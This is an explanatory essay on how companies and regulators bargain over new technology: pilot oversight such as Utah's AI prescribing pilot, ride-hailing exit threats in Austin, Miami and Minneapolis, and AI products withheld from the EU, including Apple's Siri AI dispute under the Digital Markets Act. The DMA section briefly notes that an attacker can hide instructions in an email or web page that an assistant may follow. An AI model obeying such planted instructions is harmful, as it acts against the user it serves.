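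The bill would have required companies to report their operations every quarter and any crash with an injury or damage within eight hours, far quicker than the five days that federal rules allow for the most serious crashes. These reports would have helped DDOT, but council members, journalists and rival researchers could have checked a company's claims only if the department published them. The published reports would also have needed to include miles driven, because ten crashes over one million miles is a rate twenty times higher than ten crashes over twenty million.

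It also matters who judges a pilot. A company that assesses its own pilot has an interest in the result, and so does an agency whose officials promoted it. Letting opponents judge creates the same problem. Boston's proposed ordinance would have let driverless cars operate commercially only after an advisory board agreed, and the board would have had to include the Teamsters, a drivers' union and two other labour bodies. Workers have a fair claim to be heard about their jobs, but a board with several members whose unions want a human in every car is unlikely to test neutrally whether the car needs one.

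Pilots also differ in whether they end or continue if nobody acts. When New York's permit for eight cars ran out, the testing it covered was no longer lawful without a new permission. A pilot that continues until somebody votes to end it favors the company, because any delay keeps it running. Washington's bill had a three-year permit that would end unless the company renewed it, but by then DDOT would have had to turn away thousands of riders to let it expire.

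A fixed end date also has drawbacks. Companies have little reason to build a charging depot for a service that may end in twelve months, and riders who sold their cars would be stranded if an agency was slow to decide. One compromise is to let the service continue at its existing size while officials decide, with a deadline for the decision. Companies would have a reason to supply evidence promptly, since they couldn't expand without it, and officials wouldn't have to cut off riders because a report was late.

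Advocates also worry about pilots and studies that can never end in approval. Washington State allows tests with a human operator but offers no clear route from there to a commercial service. Masley argues that demands to study the effects on jobs first often work as a ban, and wants laws that require the agency to issue a permit within a set time once a company meets written conditions. Such a law would have prevented DDOT's long silence. But an agency that discovered a danger the conditions did not cover might have no lawful reason to refuse.

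### Sandboxes and Utah's prescribing pilots

Some governments have a standing procedure for pilots, called a regulatory sandbox. A company applies to try a product that existing rules would forbid or make impractical. The regulator then relaxes particular rules for that company, for a limited time and under supervision. Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI systems.

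A company in a sandbox has to ask permission before it launches, which Uber did not do. The sandbox also lets officials learn from real customers before they write general rules. But the regulator that admits a company may come to want it to succeed, and the company can tell investors and other governments that an official body let it in. One agency can usually grant the exemption without a legislative vote, so the people most exposed to the risk may have had no say.

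Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 that can agree to relax state rules for a company while it tests a product. The state has since let one company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for people with chronic conditions. On 5 October 2026 it went further, with a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. Supervision loosens in stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

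Acne is a sensible choice for a first trial. The AI can prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so a mistake should usually mean irritation or a few wasted weeks, and the patient can stop the treatment. If Utah ended the pilot, patients could go back to seeing a doctor, which makes the pilot far easier to reverse than a transport service that people have come to depend on.

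The early stages protect patients in different ways. While a doctor approves every prescription beforehand, a bad one should never reach the patient. When the doctor reviews prescriptions afterwards, the patient may already have started the treatment, but somebody can still call and tell them to stop. Once doctors review only a sample, nobody will check most of the prescriptions.

A hundred patients are enough to find common errors but too few to find rare ones reliably. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 20, the doctor will almost certainly see several. If it does so with one in 200, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 39% among the first 100 patients and about 92% among the first 500. For one in 1,000, the chance is only about 39% even after 500 patients. These figures assume that the doctor recognises every mistake, but a doctor who sees only the photographs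 and answers that the AI collected may miss whatever the AI failed to ask about.

The weekly sample finds rare mistakes slowly. Suppose the service grows to 400 patients a week, the AI makes a serious mistake with one in 200, and a doctor checks 20 cases a week. The AI would then make about two serious mistakes a week, each with a one in 20 chance of being in the sample. On average, the doctor would take ten weeks to find one, and by then about 20 patients would have had a bad prescription. A doctor who checked 100 cases a week would find one in about two weeks.

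Each stage also ends after a set number of patients rather than a set time. Acne treatments often take six to twelve weeks to work. If 50 people a day signed up, the first stage would end in two days and the second eight days later, before anyone knew whether the first patients' skin had improved or reacted badly. A minimum of, say, three months per stage would let the doctors judge the results as well as the prescriptions. It would slow the company's growth somewhat and make the service a little less convenient for patients.

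Another weakness of counting patients is that supervision could loosen after the hundredth patient even if the AI had a bad record. A better rule would restart the stage if doctors overturned the AI's decisions more than a set number of times. In a 100-patient stage, for example, the state could require a restart after more than two changes that mattered to a patient's health, or after any dangerous mistake by the AI. The state should also decide beforehand whether the doctors who count those changes work for the company or for someone with no stake in the result, and publish the totals at each stage.

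Nolla Health says that its pilot is the first of its kind in the United States, so the pilot will presumably help when the company approaches other states. Officials there should learn more from a published error rate than from the fact that the pilot took place. Utah will also have to decide what follows the pilot, because a sandbox exempts one company without changing the general rule. If the state keeps renewing the exemption and never changes the rule, Nolla Health would keep a legal advantage over its rivals without the legislature ever having voted to grant one.

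## Leaving a market, or threatening to

A company that already has customers in a market can make an exit threat, saying it will leave if lawmakers adopt or keep a rule. Waymo could not pressure the council in Washington this way because it had no riders there. Some companies leave without warning, which gives lawmakers no chance to change their minds first. Others stop because a regulator orders them to, as California did with Cruise in 2023. An ordered withdrawal puts pressure on the company, which loses income, and is little evidence of what the company thinks of the rules.

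### How an exit threat works

A company that leaves a market gives up its profit there and may have to pay to win its customers back. The public loses only the difference between the service and the next best alternative. Someone who can switch to a similar app loses a few minutes, while a nurse who finishes work at 3 a.m. in a suburb without buses may lose much more. Rivals weaken a threat to leave because they reduce the public's loss and may keep the company's customers for good.

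A hypothetical example shows when lawmakers should believe a company's threat to leave. A ride-hailing company makes $10 million a year in a city, and a new rule would cost it $4 million a year. If it complied, it would still make $6 million, so a company that cared only about this city would stay, even if it had threatened to leave. But suppose several other cities of the same size are considering the same rule. If leaving the first city would keep the rule out of two others, the company would give up $6 million a year to save $8 million, so it should leave. If leaving would keep the rule out of only one other city, the company would lose $2 million a year overall.

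If a company's exit from a city leaves residents stranded, other cities may decide against the rule it objected to. If rivals move in and comply without much trouble, more cities may adopt the rule, and the company will have given up its profit in the first city only to face the same rule in others.

Leaving can also be worthwhile when a higher level of government can overturn the rule. Suppose the state has a 30% chance of overturning a city's rule after one year if the company stays and complies, and an 80% chance if the company leaves and its customers complain to their legislators. If the company leaves, it returns after a year whether or not the state overturns the rule. Over ten years, staying is worth about $71 million and leaving about $83 million, so the company should leave if it can win its customers back for less than $12 million. This holds even if no other city would have copied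 the rule.

Lawmakers cannot see a company's compliance costs, and the company has an obvious reason to exaggerate them. It can make later threats to leave more believable by carrying one out in a place where it has little to lose. Uber and Lyft stopped serving Galveston, Midland and Corpus Christi over local rules before their dispute with Austin came to a vote, according to Mekelburg (2016). They may have left simply because these small Texas markets were not worth the trouble.

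### Austin, 2016 and 2017

In December 2015, Austin's council passed an ordinance requiring fingerprint background checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft wanted to keep using their own checks, which let new drivers start sooner. A political committee they backed collected enough signatures to force a public vote on repeal, Proposition 1. Both companies said they would stop service the Monday after the vote if they lost.

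Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on the campaign, according to Fortune's *Here's Why Uber and Lyft May Leave Austin* (2016). Kang describes television advertisements with the plea "Don't take Uber away" and an option in the app to request a horse-drawn carriage, which mocked a council member whose rules Uber called 19th-century. On 7 May 2016 voters rejected the proposition by 56% to 44%, on turnout of about 17%, according to Austin Monitor's *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated* (2016). The companies left Austin on 9 May.

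David Butts, who led the campaign against the proposition, thought Uber had "decided they were going to make Austin an example to the nation", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber and Lyft to leave Austin. Why do they oppose fingerprinting?*. Butts was an opponent guessing at Uber's motives, but Uber's behaviour elsewhere gives his guess some support. The company was operating in two other American cities that required fingerprints, so the checks alone did not make a city unprofitable. Uber could probably have served Austin at a profit, and concern that other cities would copy Austin would explain why it left. It also had its credibility to protect, because it had said publicly that it would leave.

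An estimated 10,000 drivers lost their work, according to The Texas Tribune (2016). But rival services, most of which had existed before the vote, grew quickly. Six, including Fasten, Fare and RideAustin, agreed to fingerprint their drivers, Fortune (2016) reported. Fasten charged drivers a flat 99 cents a ride and did not raise fares at busy times. RideAustin was a new non-profit that started with $7 million from the local technology industry, according to Axios' *What Minneapolis can learn from Uber and Lyft's year-long exit in Austin* (2024).

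These services replaced much of what the city had lost. Austin collected $915,732 in fees from them in about a year, according to Xconomy's *Uber, Lyft Return to Austin With Tech Edge, But Upstarts Grew Roots* (2017). If all of that came from the city's 1% charge on fares, passengers spent about $92 million on rides.

Researchers asked 1,840 former Uber and Lyft users how they now made the kind of trip they had last taken with either company. According to the University of Michigan's *Evidence that Uber, Lyft reduce car ownership*, 42% used another app, 3% took public transport, 41% drove their own cars, and 9% had bought an extra car for the purpose. Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Measuring the Impact of Disruption of Uber/Lyft in Austin, Texas* puts the share who switched to personal vehicles at 45%. Most users therefore had a substitute, but for about half it was a car. The survey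 covered only former users. Surveys cited by Kang found that most residents got along without the two companies fairly easily.

The state then overruled the city. Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 100 on 29 May 2017, and Uber and Lyft resumed service in Austin the same day, 385 days after leaving. The law required annual background checks but not fingerprinting, and a statewide permit costing $5,000 a year, according to Next City. It took effect at once because more than two-thirds of each chamber had supported it, The Texas Tribune reported.

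The departure probably helped the bill, but it is hard to tell how much. A similar bill had failed in 2015, before the companies left. *Governor Abbott Signs Bill Ending Local Regulations Of Transportation Network Companies* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2017) quotes Abbott complaining that a patchwork of rules was "forcing businesses out" of the state, an argument that was much easier to illustrate after the companies left Austin. But 41 other states had already adopted comprehensive ride-hailing laws, according to The Texas Tribune, and in most of them no large city had lost service first.

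The local companies had little protection when Uber and Lyft came back with discounts. RideAustin's ridership fell 62% in a week, from about 50,000 rides a week to about 20,000, CultureMap Austin reported. RideAustin's chief executive considered 20,000 roughly the minimum it needed to survive. Fare closed its Austin service about a week after the two companies returned, according to The Texas Tribune (2017), and RideAustin closed in 2020. Uber and Lyft lost income during their year away but regained customers quickly.

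Four months before the Austin vote, a similar threat had worked in Miami-Dade County, Florida. The chairman of the county commission, a former taxi driver, proposed rules that Uber said would make it impossible to operate. Uber told its customers by email that it would leave and asked them to write to their commissioners. The chairman withdrew the proposal within days, and the commission voted 10 to 2 to give preliminary approval to an ordinance that Uber supported. The commissioners had some reason to doubt the threat, because Uber evidently valued the market. According to Hughes's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, Uber and Lyft paid about $4 million in fines in the county as a cost of doing business.

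Kang thinks Austin differed from Miami because its residents relied less on ride-hailing, since three-quarters of them commuted by car. That may be part of the explanation, but many people in Miami drive too. Who made the decision probably also mattered. Miami-Dade commissioners heard mainly from people with a stake in Uber, while any registered voter in Austin could take part, including people who never used the app and were tired of the advertisements.

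### California in 2020 and Minneapolis in 2024

In August 2020 a San Francisco judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their California drivers as employees, under a state law that had taken effect in January. The judge gave them ten days to appeal. Both companies said they could not change their business that quickly and would have to suspend service. On 20 August Lyft announced it would stop at midnight, but an appeals court paused the order a few hours later, and neither company suspended service.

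The threat was probably more believable than it would have been a year earlier. Uber's ride bookings had fallen by about three-quarters in the spring because of the pandemic, so a few months without California would have cost it much less than usual. Staying would also have required Uber to change the terms of work for a very large number of drivers, which would have cost much more than fingerprinting them.

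Voters were due to decide that November on Proposition 22, which would exempt the companies from the law. Uber's chief executive had said a shutdown might last until about then, so the threat showed voters what the companies said would happen if the measure failed. The measure passed with about 59% of the vote, but the companies also spent roughly $200 million on the campaign, and nobody can separate the effect of the threat from that of the advertising. The threat may also have gained the companies time in court, but the appeals court upheld the judge's order in October.

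Minnesota Governor Tim Walz vetoed a bill on drivers' pay in 2023 after Uber warned that it would cut back service across the state. In March 2024 the Minneapolis city council overrode its mayor's veto to set minimum pay for drivers at $1.40 a mile and 51 cents a minute. Uber and Lyft said they would leave when the ordinance took effect on 1 May. The council postponed it to 1 July, which gave other apps time to prepare and state legislators time to negotiate.

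In May the legislature set a statewide minimum of $1.28 a mile and 31 cents a minute. It also barred cities from setting their own rates, and both companies stayed. A driver gets at least $19.00 for a ten-mile, 20-minute ride under the state law, and would have received at least $24.20 under the city's ordinance. A study for the state had estimated that drivers needed 89 cents a mile and 49 cents a minute, or $18.70 for that ride, to earn the city's minimum wage after expenses.

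The comparison changes in slow traffic because the state law sets a lower rate per minute. The minimum pay for a three-mile, 20-minute ride is $10.04 under the state law, compared with $12.47 at the study's rates and $14.40 under the ordinance. The companies got lower rates than the council had wanted and one set of rules for the whole state. Drivers outside Minneapolis gained a minimum that the ordinance would not have given them. The threat helped the companies get better terms, but they still had to accept a pay floor of the kind Walz had vetoed a year before.

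### AI companies

On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the European Union's draft AI law, but would stop operating there if it could not. He was worried that the draft would treat general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk and place heavy obligations on them. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, accused him of attempting blackmail. On 26 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave.

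Altman's original statement was conditional and may have been a sincere warning about technical limits. It was hard to believe as a threat, because OpenAI would have given up a market of about 450 million people to rivals such as Google, and no higher authority could have overruled the EU. The final law, agreed that December, did not automatically class general-purpose models as high-risk. OpenAI and others had been lobbying for this since 2022, so the outcome is weak evidence that the remark worked. OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models in 2025, according to *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (Gounardes, 2025), a statement by two New York legislators.

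In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California. The discussion concerned the state attorney general's review of the company's plan to move its business into a new for-profit structure, not an AI safety law. The Decoder reported that $19 billion in funding depended on the restructuring. According to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025), the *Journal* had described leaving as a "last ditch effort" if regulators blocked the plan, and OpenAI replied that it had no plans to leave. A private discussion can still influence officials once it reaches the press, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI intended this.

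Moving would not easily have freed OpenAI from the review, because the attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in California, even if they are incorporated elsewhere, as OpenAI's non-profit is. Asianet Newsable, citing the *Journal*, reported that Altman eventually told Attorney General Rob Bonta he would neither leave nor sue if Bonta blocked the plan.

OpenAI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed an agreement on 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General, 2025). OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in the state, and Bonta agreed not to object to the company's restructuring. OpenAI's promise is fairly loose, because it is subject to the duties of the company's boards under Delaware law and the company can still move after giving the attorney general 21 days' notice. Still, the agreement shows that a company can bargain by promising to stay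 as well as by threatening to leave.

Critics of New York's RAISE Act, a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from developers of powerful AI models, warned in 2025 that companies might stop offering their models in the state. This was more a prediction than a threat. Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, answered that leaving such a large economy would make little sense, The Decoder reported.

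Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Governor Hochul proposed that December to replace most of the text with wording almost identical to that of a California law. The legislature later aligned the act more closely with California's. The industry got much of what it wanted, but there is little reason to attribute this to the warnings about leaving, because companies were also lobbying heavily and President Trump was preparing an order against state AI laws.

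The change also made leaving less attractive. A ride-hailing company has to check more drivers each time fingerprint rules spread to another city, but an AI company's safety plan is mostly a fixed cost. Suppose a company spends $5 million writing one for California and $200,000 adapting it for New York. It would have little reason to give up New York's customers to save $200,000. The amended act also covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company therefore cannot escape the act by moving its head office if it still sells there.

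Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments and companies, announced on X in February 2026 that it had moved its head office from Denver to the Miami area. The Denver Gazette reported that Palantir had warned in its annual report that complying with rules such as Colorado's AI law on algorithmic discrimination might be "difficult, onerous, and costly". Palantir gave no reason for the move. Denver7 called the law one possible reason, but the company was also facing protests over its work for immigration authorities.

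Palantir probably did not threaten to leave Colorado to get a law changed, because it would have had to tell the people who could change it. The governor, Jared Polis, said he did not know about the move until it was public, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported. Palantir's new address was a co-working space, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026), so it is unclear how many people were moving.

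Colorado rewrote its AI law later in 2026, but the governor had been calling for changes since 2024, and legislators had tried twice to change the law and then postponed its start, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Legislators would very likely have tried again even if Palantir had stayed.

A government can also keep an AI product off the market. In June 2026 the United States in effect suspended the release of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site summarising an article in *Politico*. The model's absence was not a bargaining tactic, because Anthropic was losing sales it wanted to make. Customers, however, may notice little difference between a model the government has held back and one its maker has withdrawn in protest.

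### When threats succeed

| Place | What the companies did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miami-Dade, 2016 | Uber threatened to leave | Commissioners gave way within days |
| Houston, 2014 and 2016 | Lyft left when the city's rules took effect in 2014, and Uber threatened to leave in 2016 | Uber stayed, and the state overrode the city's rules in 2017 |
| Austin, 2016 | Uber and Lyft left | Voters kept the rule, and the state overrode it in 2017 |
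| Santa Monica, 2018 | Bird and Lime shut off their scooters and called a rally | The city did not give way |
| California, 2020 | Uber and Lyft threatened to suspend service | A court paused the order, and voters later exempted them |
| Minneapolis, 2024 | Uber and Lyft threatened to leave | The state set lower pay rates and barred city ones |
| European Union, 2023 | Altman said OpenAI might have to leave | He took it back in two days, and the law passed |

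In Austin and Minneapolis, the companies got better terms from the state legislature than from the city. In California in 2020, voters could similarly use a ballot measure to override the law the judge was enforcing. A company's only leverage was that it might leave or stay away in places where nobody could overrule the lawmakers, as in the EU. Miami-Dade shows that this can be enough when officials are nervous, especially before they have passed the rule, because dropping a proposal is easier than repealing a law.

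Santa Monica's scooters had fewer defenders. Kang notes that scooter companies had no large group of drivers whose income depended on them, and that scooters on the pavement annoyed people. Some residents were presumably pleased when the scooters stopped for the day. AI companies have no such drivers either, though businesses that build a company's model into their products might defend it. Ordinary users can switch to another chatbot in minutes, so a threat to leave would be much stronger if every major company made it together.

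These well-known cases probably make exit threats look more successful than they are, because a company that backs down has no reason to announce it and journalists seldom write about a service that carries on as before. In April 2016, Uber threatened to leave Houston unless the city repealed its rules. More than a year later, Planetizen, in an item on the companies' return to Austin, quoted a report that mentioned in brackets that Uber was "already operating in Houston". Some successful threats also go unreported, since a legislator who drops a bill after a private phone call may not say why.

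Lawmakers facing a threat to leave can check how the company behaves where a similar rule already applies. When Uber threatened to leave Austin over a fingerprinting rule, its drivers were already giving their fingerprints in Houston, about 160 miles away.

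## Withholding AI products from a region

In 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe, then took the remark back within two days. Since then, other companies have each kept a single AI product out of the European Union while selling everything else there. This costs a company much less than leaving, because the company keeps its customers and most of its income. It probably also puts less pressure on lawmakers, since people seldom miss a product they have never had. The largest dispute of this kind began in June 2026, when Apple announced that a new AI version of its voice assistant, Siri, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU.

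### How companies fence off a region

The simplest way to withhold a product from a region is to check each visitor's IP address, which every device needs to connect to the internet. Commercial databases list the country to which each block of addresses belongs, so a website can look up a visitor's country and refuse service. Users can get round this in about a minute with a virtual private network, which sends their traffic through a computer in another country. Roaming also makes the check less reliable, because an American's phone in Paris usually connects through its home network and so appears to be in the United States.

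It is harder for users to disguise their location when a company checks their account details. The company can ask for a phone number or a payment card, and the first digits of a card number identify the issuing bank. App stores give each account a home country, and developers choose the countries where people can download their apps. Users can change their account's country, but they usually need a payment method from the new country and may have to cancel subscriptions first.

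When Apple held back Apple Intelligence, its first set of AI features, from the EU in 2024, it blocked the features on an iPhone only if the phone was in the EU and its owner's account was registered there. EU customers travelling outside the EU could still use them, as could visitors from outside the EU.

Regional restrictions can also shut out people the company meant to include. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *No Siri AI in visionOS 27 with a non-US Apple ID*, a user reported that French owners of Apple's Vision Pro headset could not get Siri AI even after setting the language to English and the country to the United States, although Apple had promised it to EU owners of that device. European developers also cannot test the new Siri features on an iPhone. One asked on the same forum, in *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, how to check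 an app for customers in countries that have Siri AI. The restrictions may therefore hurt small European developers more than EU officials.

Licence terms are technically the weakest way to withhold an AI model from a region, because they work only if people there obey them. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can copy them. The licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, barred people living in the EU and companies based mainly there from using its image-reading models. It still let Europeans use products that others had built on those models. A French start-up was therefore not allowed to build a photo app on them, but its customers could use an American rival's app that ran on them.

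OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, after an order from the country's data protection authority. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around blocks rose over the same period. Determined users apparently regained access quickly. They are also the people most likely to write to a legislator, so a block they can bypass weakens any political pressure from withholding a product. Such a block may still satisfy a regulator that the company has made a reasonable effort.

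### What the Digital Markets Act requires of an assistant

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the EU passed in 2022, sets duties in advance for very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The European Commission applies it to particular services, which for Apple are the App Store, the Safari browser and the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad. The Mac and the Vision Pro fall outside the DMA (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*), so Apple could offer Siri AI on those devices in the EU without the same duties.

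The most important provision of the EU's Digital Markets Act for AI assistants is Article 6(7), which requires a gatekeeper to give rival providers free access to the same hardware and software features, controlled through the operating system, that its own services use. According to Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, an AI assistant needs a way for the user to call it up, access to what the user is doing, permission to act in other apps, and enough computing power on the phone.

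Suppose someone asks an assistant to move Thursday's dinner to eight o'clock and tell Anna. The assistant must respond while the phone is in a pocket, find the booking in an email, change it in the restaurant's app and send Anna a message. A rival that can work only inside its own app might write the message, but the user would have to copy and send it, and change the booking by hand. Scott Morton, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, doubts that such a rival would attract any users.

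The Commission had already drafted detailed requirements of this kind for Google's Android. Google would have to let phones listen for a rival's wake word as well as "Hey Google", and let rivals read the data that Google's apps share with Gemini, its assistant. Rivals would get the same response times as Gemini. They would also need no more consent prompts than Gemini does, because platforms have previously discouraged people from using competitors by showing them repeated warnings.

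According to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, the law lets a gatekeeper take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect its system, if it can justify them, and rivals get access only with the user's consent. It is hard to decide what counts as necessary. Siri AI works from an index of the user's messages and other data. According to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, told the French site Numerama that an outside company could read all of a person's messages and delete their photos without their knowledge.

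An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page, and an assistant that reads the text may follow them. Apple's own assistant has to read emails and web pages too, so opening the phone to rivals increases this risk but doesn't create it. *Siri AI* (Szczepanski, 2026) makes a fairer complaint, that legislators wrote the law before AI agents could act on a person's behalf.

### The 18 months

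Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that it would delay Siri AI in the EU. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), the company had designed a "Trusted System Agent", an intermediary through which other assistants could safely use the same capabilities as Siri. It had offered to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. Apple wrote that the Commission had refused this and every other proposal, and that there was no timetable for a launch.

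Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, responded the next day that the decision was Apple's alone because nothing in the DMA stopped it from introducing products. He said Apple had not looked for a lawful solution and had simply asked for an 18-month exemption. Chan (2026) reported in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* that Regnier compared the Commission to a police officer who would not exempt a driver from the speed limit.

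Apple and the Commission agree that Apple wanted to launch Siri AI immediately and that its rivals would have had to wait for equal access. If Siri AI had arrived with the new iPhone software in September 2026, the 18 months would have ended in March 2028. Apple calls its offer a phased introduction, while the Commission calls it an exemption. The Commission's description seems more accurate, because Article 6(7) requires gatekeepers to give rivals access to features that their own services already use.

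Apple and the European Commission disagree about how fully Apple had worked out its proposal. Politis' *Apple-EU Clash Deepens Over New AI-Powered Siri* reports that Apple proposed a Trusted System Agent in November 2025. MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026) reports that a Commission official told the *Financial Times* that contact about it had been limited and that Apple had given no concrete details. Publishing the proposal would settle the matter, but neither side has done so.

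The official also said the Commission would not wait because Siri AI could have become entrenched during the "at least two years if not more" before other companies had a chance to compete. The Commission was trying to prevent a fait accompli. An iPhone owner who had used Siri AI daily until 2028 would have little reason to try another assistant, even a better one.

The Commission's treatment of Google makes its position look less even-handed. Gemini was already on Android phones when the Commission opened formal proceedings in January 2026 to specify how Google should let in rivals. The Commission had until 27 July to make its measures binding. The draft measures set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for most changes and 1 July 2027 for letting users choose their own wake word. Google would have five to eleven months after the decision to comply, and Gemini could keep running in the meantime.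 The Commission gave Apple none of the 18 months it asked for. An official pointed out a relevant difference, that Google had made changes to Android before the Commission opened the consultation. But a company watching both cases could reasonably conclude that it is better to launch and negotiate afterwards.

Launching without permission would still have been risky for Apple. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. Apple's revenue was about $416 billion in its 2025 financial year, so the maximum fine is about $42 billion. However, the Commission's April 2025 fine against Apple, over App Store rules, was €500 million.

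### From the June call to December

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, spoke by video on 30 June, according to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026). Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* carried the Commission's statement, which gave no details beyond "topics of common interest". Apple did not comment. By then officials had received hundreds of emails from consumers who accused them of denying Europeans the new technology. Uber's "de Blasio" button had produced far more emails in New York, but it showed the petition to people who were trying to get a ride.

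By mid-August the Commission had added an answer about Siri AI to its public questions and answers on the DMA. It wrote that Apple had asked for an exemption of "18+ months" and that granting one would be against the law. It also promised to keep talking to Apple about a safe solution that complied with the rules.

Apple released the new iPhone software in September without Siri AI for EU users. An update on 26 October added more languages for Siri AI, but the assistant was still unavailable on EU iPhones, according to MacRumors. In December, John Ternus, who had succeeded Cook, said during a visit to Berlin that Apple wanted to make the assistant available to everybody but held to its principles, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Apple-Chef* (2026).

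### Earlier delays

Apple and other companies had kept AI products out of the EU before, usually for a few months.

| Product | First launch | Arrival in the EU | Delay | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard, a chatbot | 21 March 2023, US and UK | 13 July 2023 | 114 days | Local regulation |
| Meta's Llama models that read images | 25 September 2024 | Excluded by licence | Still excluded in Llama 4, April 2025 | "Unpredictable" European regulation |
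| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024, US English | 31 March 2025 | 154 days | DMA |
| Live translation on AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | About three months | DMA |
| Siri AI on iPhones | September 2026 | Not yet | Open | DMA |

Bard's delay in the EU ended after Google changed the product, without any change in the law. In June 2023 the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google's handling of personal data in the EU, said that Google planned to launch that week but had not supplied an assessment of the privacy risks. Google postponed the launch, gave users more information and controls, and opened Bard in the EU a month later. It also agreed to report back to the regulator after three months.

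Apple's delay of Apple Intelligence in the EU is harder to interpret, because the features needed translation as well as legal advice. They launched only in American English, and the update that brought them to EU iPhones also added French, German, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. So most Europeans would probably have had to wait for their own language even without the DMA. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, noted that the 2026 delay, unlike the previous one, had no timetable.

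Apple held back live translation on AirPods because of the DMA but brought it to Europe with a software update in December 2025, according to BGR's *iOS 26.2 Is Now Available*. In February 2024, Apple announced that it would remove an existing feature from EU iPhones, the ability to run web apps from the home screen, saying that securing them under the DMA would take too much work. Fifteen days later, after talks with the Commission, it decided to keep the feature. Apple did not need a change in the law in any of these cases.

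A list like this does not show how often European law delays AI products. Markeviciute (2026), who is critical of the DMA, writes that a growing number of technology companies are delaying or withholding features in the EU. That is plausible, but calculating a rate would also require the number of features that arrived on time, and attributing the delays to European law would require a comparison with other countries. Bard, for example, did not reach Canada until February 2024, almost eleven months after the American launch, although Canada has nothing like the DMA. During the delay, Google was fighting a Canadian law that made platforms pay news publishers, a dispute it settled in November 2023.

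The best related evidence that European rules can keep a lot of software off the market comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. But most of those apps came from small developers for whom compliance was expensive. Apple and Google can easily afford lawyers, so the finding may not apply to them.

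### Therapy apps in Illinois

American states can have the same effect. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own, though licensed professionals may still use it for administrative work such as scheduling. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. If it counted every user as a separate violation, an app with 5,000 users in Illinois could owe $50 million.

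That September, the Associated Press reported that the makers of these apps had reacted in different ways. Ash, an emotional support app, blocked new users in Illinois. People who tried to download it saw a message calling the law misguided and urging them to email their legislators. Earkick, a rival, stayed available but stopped describing its chatbot in medical terms and called it a tool for "self care" instead. Other companies changed nothing and waited to see how the state would interpret the law.

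Ash's message is better evidence of political intent than anything Apple has published, because Ash used it to ask users to lobby against the rule and gave them an immediate way to do so. It does not show that Ash withdrew in order to lobby. The fines were reason enough for a start-up to leave a state with about 4% of Americans, and once Ash had decided to leave, it lost nothing more by sending the message. Earkick tried to move its product into a category the law did not cover, which Pollman calls categorical arbitrage.

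Ash argued in its message that the law had shut out a specialised app while leaving general chatbots alone. The complaint had some merit, since someone in Illinois who wanted to talk to an AI about a divorce could still open ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not sell as therapy. Because people had this alternative, Ash's withdrawal also put less pressure on legislators.

### Legal caution, unfinished work or pressure

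A company may withhold a product because it fears breaking the law, has not finished the work the law requires, or hopes disappointed customers will push lawmakers to back down. Public statements seldom show which reason applies, since a company that was behind schedule or trying to pressure lawmakers would also prefer to cite the law.

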